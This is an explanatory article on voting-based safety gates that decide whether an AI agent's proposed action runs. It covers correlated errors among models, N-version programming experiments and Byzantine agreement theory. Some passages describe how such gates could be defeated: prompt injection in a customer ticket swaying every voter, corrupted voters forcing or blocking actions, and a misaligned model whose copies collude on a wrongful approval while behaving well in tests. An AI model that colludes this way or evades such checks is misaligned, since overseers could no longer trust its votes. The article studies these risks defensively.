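# Can adversaries or a capable model game disagreement-based safety gates?

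## What is a disagreement-based safety gate?

A disagreement-based safety gate lets an AI system take an action only when enough separately produced answers favour it. Each answer comes from a voter, which can be one of several models or one sample, meaning a single run of a language model that may answer differently each time. When the voters split, the gate refuses the action or escalates it to a person or a stronger check. Designers hope that most voters will rarely make the same mistake at once, so that a split will warn of the mistake.

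Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its cloud storage, and the agent proposes to delete a customer's database. Five voters review the proposal, and the deletion runs only if at least four of them choose it. In April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Nobody can step in that quickly, so the check has to come beforehand. The gate acts after the agent has proposed an action but before the software that carries out its commands has run it. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing such agents, calls this moment the "commitment point".

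A company could also guard that moment with fixed rules instead of a vote. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a gate in which a language model picks an action from a fixed list and an ordinary program, containing no language model, allows or denies it. If the program is correct and every action has to pass through it, nothing the model writes can make a denied action run. But someone has to write down in advance which deletions are allowed, and for many actions nobody can write such a rule. An agreement gate uses the judgement of several models instead. Its verdict therefore depends on the models' outputs, which outsiders and the models themselves may be able to influence.

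### From five answers to one decision

The gate first sends each voter the customer's request, the relevant records and the proposed command. Each voter answers without seeing the others' answers.

The gate must then determine which answers count as the same. This is trivial when the only choices are "run" and "refuse", but harder when the voters write their own commands. One voter may delete the database in a single step while another empties it table by table, which does the same damage with different text. *Redefining the Pareto Frontier with AWX, a Swarm-Native Agent Orchestration* (Gupta, Billa and Amatriain, 2026) describes a system that uses several tests of sameness. It compares labels or numbers where the task has them, and it runs candidate computer programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. A test that is too loose is also dangerous, because it could treat five voters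 who agree that the storage needs a clean-up as having agreed to delete something.

The gate then compares the amount of agreement with a threshold θ. Gupta and colleagues write the amount of agreement as a signal σ, computed from the answers a₁ to aₘ on a case x. The gate keeps the case if σ(a₁, …, aₘ; x) ≥ θ. In the database example, σ is the number of votes for deletion and θ is four. This is a k-of-n gate, here four-of-five. When k equals n, it is a unanimity gate.

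Finally, the gate acts, refuses or escalates. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations that mix people and AI agents, describes a simple version of the unanimity gate. The proposal stands if every review agrees with it, and if any review disagrees, a separate human decides. Designers have to specify what happens when reviewers split, because a vote does not always produce a winner. In *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle cases inside institutions, three specialist agents sometimes recommend three different actions, and a strict majority vote leaves those cases unresolved. For the database, the safe default is clearly to keep it, since the company can still delete it later.

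### Where the votes come from

The cheapest way to collect votes is to sample one model several times, but some models almost always give the same answer. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven models were given strategic choices five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 48.1%. A gate that required unanimity across those samples would have stopped about 7% of Claude's choices and more than half of Llama's, but that difference is weak evidence of which model chose better.

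A panel of different models takes more to set up but may catch errors that a single model repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the regime in which a model gives the same wrong answer in sample after sample. They found that, in this regime, different models disagree more on incorrect answers than on correct ones. Their models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the study does not establish how large the benefit is for frontier models. An intermediate option is to have one model play several roles under different instructions, which varies the viewpoint but leaves the model's knowledge and its gaps unchanged.

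A gate can also compare the probabilities that models give to an output instead of counting votes. Suppose one model gives "delete" a probability of 0.9 and "archive" 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Adding the smaller probability for each option gives an overlap of 0.2, where 1 means the models' probabilities are identical and 0 means the models have no outputs in common. An algorithm called consensus sampling is based on this comparison, which requires access to the models' probabilities. The comparison also provides more information than a vote, since a single sample cannot distinguish a 55% preference from a 99% one.

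### Gates in use in 2026

Companies already run gates of this kind, mostly to save money or improve a judgement. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes an AI research system for search ranking at a large online travel platform. Three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) separately receive the same context and vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep or revert a code change. The majority decides, and a human scientist settles disagreements about direction using the models' written reasons. Wu and Hsieh use the vote only for these two decisions because it triples the cost, and they saw no benefit on routine work that justified it.

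Gupta and colleagues at Expedia use disagreement to save money. In their system, several models answer first, and an expensive model is called only when they fail to agree. On 11,072 images from a large consumer platform, the first tier of models settled 89.1%, and 0.7% reached the most expensive model. The whole run cost less than a quarter of what using that model alone would have cost.

The uses closest to safety are still experiments. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had one model judge online comments in five roles, including one focused on harm and one on free expression. They counted four matching verdicts out of five as agreement, and also looked at the reasons behind the verdicts. Their main candidates for human review were comments on which the roles gave similar reasons but opposite verdicts. Such cases may need a person because a better model would not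 settle them.

A wrong agreement in the commercial systems results in a mislabelled picture or a wasted experiment, but in the database example it loses the whole database. A gate that is good enough for sorting images may therefore be nowhere near good enough for protecting a database.

### Two ways to fail

False agreement occurs when enough voters choose the same wrong or harmful action for the gate to pass it. For example, if an agent mistakes a live database for an abandoned test copy and four voters make the same mistake, the gate allows the deletion and the data is lost.

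The opposite failure is blocking a harmless action. For example, the customer did close the account and ask for deletion, but two voters refuse anyway. Ordinary noise will cause some of these blocks. When someone causes the disagreement on purpose, the failure is forced abstention.

Raising the threshold makes one failure less likely and the other more likely. The figures below assume that each of the five voters is wrong 10% of the time, in either direction, and that their mistakes are independent.

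| Votes needed | A wrongful deletion passes | The gate blocks a rightful deletion | Refusals that suffice to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 1 |

Requiring unanimity scores very well on one measure and very badly on another. It also gives every voter a veto, so an attacker who can sway one voter can stop the agent. *DiscernBench* contains a mild case of this with no attacker involved. Two of three specialists recommended going ahead with a routine request, one raised a concern about oversight, and the model that combined their advice escalated it. Replacing that model with a majority vote generally led to fewer harmless cases being escalated.

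The trade can be a good one. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, let each of 13 models answer a question about a report only if enough of the other 12 also gave an answer. The share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of roughly 17%, while the share of answerable questions they declined rose by 1 point. However, this was a loose test of agreement, because the other models had to agree that the report contained an answer but not on what the answer was.

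### Four sources of failure

The table's reassuring numbers apply only if voters err independently. Even without an adversary, voters may make correlated errors, failing on the same cases more often than independence predicts. *Recursive Organization Improvement* includes the extreme case, in which a single random draw decides whether all the agents err together. With a 10% error rate, the wrongful deletion then passes 10% of the time whatever the threshold, so the four extra voters add no protection. But these errors don't adapt to the gate, so engineers can measure how often they happen and expect roughly the same rate next month, provided the cases stay similar.

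That reassurance does not hold if an outside attacker controls some of the input. All five voters read the customer's support ticket, and its author may have included text that the models follow as an instruction (prompt injection). A single ticket can therefore influence every voter at once, and the attacker needs to change only two votes to force an abstention.

Corrupted voters are harder to deal with because they need not respond to the ticket at all. A voter with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including telling different parties different things. With one such voter, a four-of-five gate passes the wrongful deletion after three honest voters make a mistake, instead of four. Two such voters can block every deletion. The problem is worse if the voters have to negotiate. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), where language-model agents exchanged messages to settle on a common value,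 a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports failures even when there were enough honest agents that, according to classical theory, a suitable procedure exists.

Limits on the number of corrupted voters don't help if the model itself is the problem. Suppose training has left a model with a goal that the deletion would serve, and the company uses that same model for the proposal and all five votes, so that no honest majority is left. The copies could all vote "approve" without exchanging messages if that choice stands out to each of them (a Schelling point). On a panel of different models, the model would need others to cooperate, which amounts to collusion if the developers forbid it. The single-model case is the worst, at least in theory, because such a model could vote correctly in every test and wrongly on the one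 action that matters. Its measured error rate would then predict very little. Whether current models can do this, or show any inclination to, is an empirical question.

### Why agreement is not correctness

All four problems arise because counting votes measures how consistent the voters are, and consistency is evidence of correctness only if another condition holds.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines when agreement among independent samples of one model shows that an answer is right. As the number of samples grows, the share of the most common answer settles at the probability the model gives that answer, whether or not it is right. More samples therefore give a more precise estimate of the model's most likely answer, but no further information about whether it is correct. Suppose, however, that no single wrong answer takes more than 1/L of the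 total error probability. A wrong answer's share then settles at 1/L or less, so an answer whose share settles above 1/L must be right. With L = 2, agreement above one half is proof. With L = 1, the errors can all fall on one wrong answer, so the threshold rises to 1 and no level of agreement proves anything.

The database vote is an example of that last case. It has only two options, so there is only one way to be wrong and L is always 1. Agreement can still count as evidence if each voter is more likely right than wrong about this database and their mistakes are largely independent, but the votes alone cannot confirm either assumption. Where L can exceed 1, someone has to estimate it in advance on questions with known answers, and an attacker can choose other questions.

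Manna, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, show that the assumptions can fail badly with current models and no attacker. When a step in their materials-science software fails, a language model may choose a repair from a list or stop. Manna and colleagues gave 53 such failures to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, ten times each, then checked what would happen if the software acted only when k of the ten answers agreed. Raising k left more cases for a person but hardly reduced the harmful repairs. On one failure, where the right answer was to stop, 89 of 90 answers picked the same wrong repair. They traced this to a sentence of guidance in the prompt that conflated two different faults. This common cause made models from three companies fail together, and no vote among them would have exposed it.

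Independence is also easy to destroy by accident. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three agents answer medical questions, read a shared summary of their analyses and vote again. The agents became unanimous more often, but their agreement became nearly useless for spotting errors. On a standard US test, unanimous final answers were correct 81–94% of the time, depending on the model, if the agents had also been unanimous before the summary, but 58–63% of the time if they had first split two to one. A gate that uses only the final vote gives both groups the same score.

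## How often do voters agree on a wrong answer when nobody is attacking?

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Its computers had rejected the only correct reading from three sensors.

The sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, and the A320 has automatic protections that should prevent a stall. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the fuselage without the sensor covers that the repair manual required. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, and both stuck at almost the same value.

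According to French investigators' 2010 report, the computers compared the three sensors' values and rejected one if it differed significantly from the other two. That rule works well when only one sensor is faulty. On this flight the two frozen sensors agreed, so the computers accepted their values and rejected the working sensor's, and the stall protection responded wrongly.

The vote was only one of several causes. The crew had filed the wrong kind of flight plan for a test flight, so controllers refused to let them carry out their tests. The crew fitted some in on the way back. They tried the low-speed test at about 3,000 feet, although it was normally done at 10,000 feet or higher. They slowed the aircraft on purpose, expecting its protections to activate. After the stall, the controls switched to a mode in which the pilots had to trim the aircraft by hand, and they didn't. The investigators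 treated the improvised test as the primary cause.

Still, the sensors are a clear case of false agreement in a two-of-three gate, with the water as the common cause. Even two very reliable sensors would have failed together, because the same rinse reached both. The rule also discarded the working sensor's disagreement, which was useful information. A gate in front of a database can pause when votes disagree and let a person review the action, whereas an aircraft in flight still needs a reading.

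### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose three voters review each action an agent proposes, and the gate requires all three to agree. Each voter chooses a particular wrong action in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three choose it in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of cases, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each voter's errors have a common cause, such as a misleading line in the records that all three read. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this situation. A share π of cases makes every voter err, and on the remaining cases each of the m voters errs independently with probability α₀. The rate at which all of them err is then

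β = π + (1 − π) α₀ᵐ

π is a tenth of 5%, or 0.005. For each voter to be wrong 5% of the time overall, α₀ has to be about 0.045. With three voters, the second term adds less than 0.0001, so β is about 0.0051, or 1 in 196. False agreement is forty times as common as before, even though each voter is just as accurate. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, the gate passes about five wrong ones a day instead of one every eight days.

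Adding voters hardly helps:

| Voters, all of whom must agree | False agreement if errors are independent | False agreement if a tenth of errors have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 200 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 billion | 1 in 200 |

The rate in the right-hand column can't fall below 1 in 200, because adding voters doesn't change π. Correcting the misleading line would lower the rate far more than adding six voters would.

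### How many votes a panel is worth

Nobody knows π in advance for a real panel, and researchers usually measure the correlation between voters' errors. Each voter is scored 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right, and r is the correlation between two voters' scores. It is 0 if their errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases.

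For two voters and a single possible wrong answer, r is enough to calculate the false-agreement rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it, for error rates p₁ and p₂, as

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two voters each have an error rate of 5% and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, they make the same mistake about 2.15% of the time. Independent errors would produce 0.25 percentage points of that, and correlation adds the other 1.9. When one voter makes a mistake, the other makes it too 43% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

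For larger panels a common summary is the effective number of votes. This is the number of independent voters whose average would be as steady as the average of the correlated panel. If each voter's mark has variance σ², the average of N independent marks has variance σ²/N. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. The correlated panel is therefore worth

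N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine voters with r = 0.4 are worth 9/4.2, or about two. As the panel grows the figure approaches 1/r, which is 2.5 in this case, so even a hundred voters would not be worth three independent ones.

Voters can make correlated errors without communicating or trying to match. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) explains how this happens with repeated samples of one model. The samples are independent draws on any given question, but some questions are harder for the model than others, so errors cluster on the hard ones. A model that is wrong in 5% of its samples on every question has the same error rate as one that is always wrong on 5% of questions and always right on the rest. For the first model, the error correlation r is 0, and a vote among a few samples removes nearly all the errors. For the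 second, r is 1, and a vote among a thousand samples is no more accurate than a single sample.

The effective number can make a panel look safer than it is. In the common-cause example above, the shared cause made false agreement forty times as common, but r was just under 0.1 and the effective number fell only from 3 to about 2.5. Rare shared failures barely affect an average, yet they account for most of the cases in which every voter is wrong.

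Chen shows that this is a general problem. With three or more voters, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. If three voters are each wrong 5% of the time and no two are correlated, they might never all fail together, or they might do so once in 400 cases, if the third fails whenever the other two do. The pairwise figures would be the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to count the joint failures, which takes many test cases when the failures are rare.

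### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. In theory, the method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

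Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Several of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are hard and that people tend to make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Contact between classmates could not explain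 the result either, because the common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

Supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected. As Knight and Leveson quote them, they argued that the student programmers had followed no disciplined development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments produced different results.

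In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered each point. They said that where UCLA had published failure rates, its programs had failed more often than their own. The 200 cases were an entry check on programs that the students had already tested. UCLA had counted few identical faults, but two quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and these shared failures defeat a vote. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that UCLA had tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested it with 20 programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

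The reply is convincing on independence. The critics may have been right that a stricter method would reduce shared failures, but they had no controlled experiment to show it. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless, and in their data a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40.

### The same experiment with coding agents

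Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used five agent systems and 23 models to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case entry check like the original one and were then tested on a million random cases.

Again the programs did not fail independently. At least two failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three.

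| Per million test cases | 27 student programs | 48 agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | less than 1 |

The bottom row follows from the programs' individual failure rates. A majority vote removes the mistakes that only one of the three programs makes, but not those that two or three share. Both experiments had many mistakes of each kind, so voting helped a great deal but still fell far short of what it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

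The agents' shared mistakes were concentrated in one calculation, the smallest circle that contains three points, which two of the launch conditions depend on. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger if the triangle they form has an obtuse angle. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. Those 21 form 210 pairs, and 121 of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language or the agent system often made no difference. A group of three that included two such programs could fail on as many as 419 cases, the most of any group.

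Voting helped the agents less than it helped the students because the agents' most common mistake was more widespread. The agents had fewer joint failures, but that figure counts the cases on which at least two programs fail, not how many programs fail on each. No more than eight of the 27 student programs failed on the same case, so a random group of three seldom included two of them.

Much of the average improvement also comes from one program. The worst of the 48 failed on 10,469 cases, more than half of all the failures. Correcting that program alone would have lowered the single-program mean from 387 to about 169, not far above the 131 that voting achieved. Voting protects well against one very bad voter, but much less against a mistake that a third of the candidates make. Picking a program from OpenAI's Codex agent could have worked better than voting, since none of its admitted programs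 failed on any case, but nobody could have known this beforehand. The experiment also covers just one specification, with one attempt per combination of agent, model and language.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On average, 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, but there were about twice as many of those tests, which makes overlap easier to detect. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from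 one model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain.

### How correlated are language models' errors?

When a gate's voters choose between answers, false agreement requires them to err on the same case and choose the same wrong answer. If the only options are "run" and "refuse", voters who err on the same case always choose the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the second condition in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a set where most questions had ten options, the answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance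 is expected because question writers make some wrong options tempting on purpose, but a gate passes a wrong answer that the voters agree on regardless of why they chose it.

More recent models also often agree on wrong answers about law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions written and checked by people with legal training. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is an average over questions, while Kim and colleagues averaged over pairs of models, so the higher figure does not show that the problem has grown. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

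All 15 models failed on five of the questions, partly because of flaws in the questions. One was about an official resolution whose text the models had not received. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models tended to choose the concrete options instead. A missing document can make all the models fail together, regardless of how similar they are. The voters in a gate could likewise all lack the same record about a database, and adding more models would not supply it.

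*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation r. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

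In Kohli's data, a gate that required all nine judges to agree would have passed 319 pairs, only a third of the total, and the judges were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. On another 22 pairs, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so the gate would have stopped those. The gate would still have cut errors a lot, because when the judges split, the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

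Some of these errors are debatable, since the sentences come from a collection chosen because people disagree about them, but that does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. They were worth two on a separate task that involved choosing the better of two answers. Rewording the prompt or making the models' answers more random changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

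Using models from different companies helps less than it appears to. In Kohli's panel the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 in pairs from the same family and 0.26 in pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The models in this study were wrong fairly often, so many of their errors would have coincided even without correlation, and differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than family. Choosing a diverse panel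 therefore requires measuring how often models are wrong together, as does deciding which unanimous votes to probe further.

Mixing models beats sampling one model repeatedly. Chen compared repeated answers from the best of a group of models with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the mixture. By the formula above, repeated samples from the single model are equivalent to at most 1.25 independent votes, while the limit for the mixture is about 2.4. With three answers each, the mixture was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average.

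Chen's main measurement used a much larger pool of 67 AI models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicts 2.1%, so joint failures were about 2.5 times as common as predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The gap was absent for two models and widened as the pool grew, as it would if the failures had a common cause. Its size also depends on how correlation is measured. Chen first used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong marks and found a 32-fold gap, but most of that was an artefact. The 2.5-fold figure instead uses an estimate of the correlation between the continuous scores assumed to lie behind the marks.

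Chen's figure for problems that all 67 models get wrong puts a ceiling on voting accuracy, because a vote can't select a right answer that no voter has given. It doesn't show how often the models agree on a wrong answer, since they may give many different wrong answers to the same problem, in which case a gate would stop.

The format of the question affects this ceiling. For each of 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, there were ten questions that no model got right. With dozens of models and only a few options, some model usually picks the right one, if only by luck. But a short list of options also makes it easier for voters to agree on the same wrong answer, which is the failure that matters for a gate, so these results don't show that multiple choice suits a gate better.

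### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share a wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. On the set of 71 models, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 5 percentage points, with a further increase if both were accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 points. One plausible reason is that strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

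In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, although repeated attempts by one strong model still failed together. This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, though the two seem to conflict. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two programs fail the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. A strong model could fail where few other models do and still give the same wrong answer as another strong model whenever both fail.

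Nogueira and colleagues' overlap score may also favour strong models. If two programs each fail one of ten tests, and it is the same test, their score is 3, the highest possible. If one program fails only that test and the other fails it and four more, the score is 1, even though the weaker program shares the better one's only failure. Pairing a strong model with a weak one often produces unequal failure counts like these, so part of the apparent independence may come from the formula.

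On balance, the evidence suggests that stronger models make more similar mistakes when choosing among fixed answers, but the question is still open for code. Little of this work covers the strongest current models. They can share a mistake, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did in the materials-science test by Manna and colleagues. But that was one failure on a prompt with a known flaw, so we can't infer much from it about how often such matches occur.

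A panel of stronger voters can be better overall even if their errors are more correlated. Two voters who are each wrong 5% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36, are both wrong about 2% of the time. Two stronger voters who are each wrong 2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong about 1% of the time. However, each voter in the stronger pair catches a smaller share of the other's mistakes, because it shares 51% of them, compared with 39% in the weaker pair.

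## What does Byzantine agreement theory guarantee?

The models in these studies were wrong by accident. Byzantine agreement theory, a branch of computer science, covers groups in which some members have Byzantine faults, meaning they may lie on purpose. Its guarantees hold whatever these members do, as long as there are few enough of them.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem of reaching agreement as a story. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals need a procedure that ensures they all adopt the same plan and that a few traitors can't steer them into a bad one.

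Lamport and colleagues reduced this to a simpler task, in which one commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. If each general in turn reports his opinion this way, all loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions and can follow the majority.

### Why three parties cannot tolerate one traitor

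Suppose a commander and two lieutenants send each other unsigned messages. Each knows who sent him a message but can't check what the sender claims to have heard from someone else.

Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he received an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.

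Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. But Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a colleague who reports an order to attack, so by the same reasoning he must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. More messages don't help if the traitor keeps his story consistent.

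A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct orders out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three orders, so they make the same decision.

Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Suppose 3f generals could tolerate f traitors. Then three generals could each simulate f of them, and one traitor among the three would control only f simulated generals. Three generals could therefore tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

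If orders are signed and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, loyal lieutenants can agree on an order however many traitors there are. A treacherous commander with two loyal lieutenants can still sign "attack" for one and "retreat" for the other. But when the lieutenants show each other their orders, both see that he signed two different ones, and both can apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict.

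Signatures help less when every member has an opinion and the group must decide by combining them. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a group can tolerate fewer than a third of its members being faulty without signatures, and fewer than half with them. If half the members are faulty, they can all claim the opposite of what the honest half thinks, and signatures don't expose this because they prove who sent an opinion but not that it is sincere.

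### Agreement, validity and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish three properties of a group decision. *What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) defines agreement as no two honest parties deciding on different values. Validity means that the decision is a proper one, though exact definitions vary. Augustine and colleagues require that at least one honest party started with the chosen value. Liveness means that the honest parties reach a decision, so a group that never decides satisfies agreement but lacks liveness. Blanton (2026), in university course notes, calls this property termination and requires the decision within a finite time.

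A decision can have all three properties that the theory guarantees and still be wrong. If five honest voters all mistake a live database for a test copy and choose to delete it, they have reached agreement, chosen a value that honest voters proposed, and decided in good time. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit for computers that vote on sensor data. A faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and their procedure ensures only that all the computers use the same ones.

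"The Byzantine Generals Problem" requires that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but it doesn't try to define a bad plan. It argues that under majority voting, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could count as bad. This argument doesn't work for a safety gate. If four honest voters split two to two over deleting a customer's database, keeping it is clearly better, and one corrupted vote should not decide the outcome.

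### Four healthy computers that disagreed

Byzantine faults can occur without a malicious participant. On 13 May 2008, a space shuttle was being fueled for mission STS-124 when one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with the remaining two, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, the last two computers disagreed with each other.

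All four computers were working properly. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a collection of such cases, the fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data. The crack shortened some pulses, and the computers' receivers differed slightly in how short a pulse they could detect. The computers therefore received different data from the same transmission, much as the lieutenants receive different orders from the treacherous commander. Four computers were enough to tolerate one such fault, but the shuttle's software for handling disagreements did not deal with Byzantine faults correctly.

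### When one trusted program counts the votes

Many safety gates avoid the generals' problem. Each voter sends one answer to an ordinary program, which counts the votes and makes the only decision, so a corrupted voter can't send conflicting answers to different recipients. If the program is correct and gives every voter the same case, the 3f + 1 bound doesn't apply, and simple arithmetic on the votes determines how many corrupted voters the gate can tolerate.

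A k-of-n gate withstands up to k − 1 corrupted voters trying to force an action, because the action still needs at least one honest vote. It withstands up to n − k trying to block one, because at least k honest voters remain to approve it. These two limits add up to n − 1, so changing k strengthens one protection and weakens the other. Withstanding f corrupted voters, whether they try to force or block actions, takes 2f + 1 voters. Withstanding one therefore takes three voters, compared with four in the Byzantine generals problem.

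The last two columns of the table show how one corrupted voter affects the database gate, assuming each of the four honest voters is independently wrong 10% of the time.

| Gate | Corrupted voters needed to force an action | Corrupted voters needed to block one | A wrongful deletion passes, with one corrupted voter in favour | The gate blocks a rightful deletion, with one corrupted voter against |
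|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.37% | 34% |
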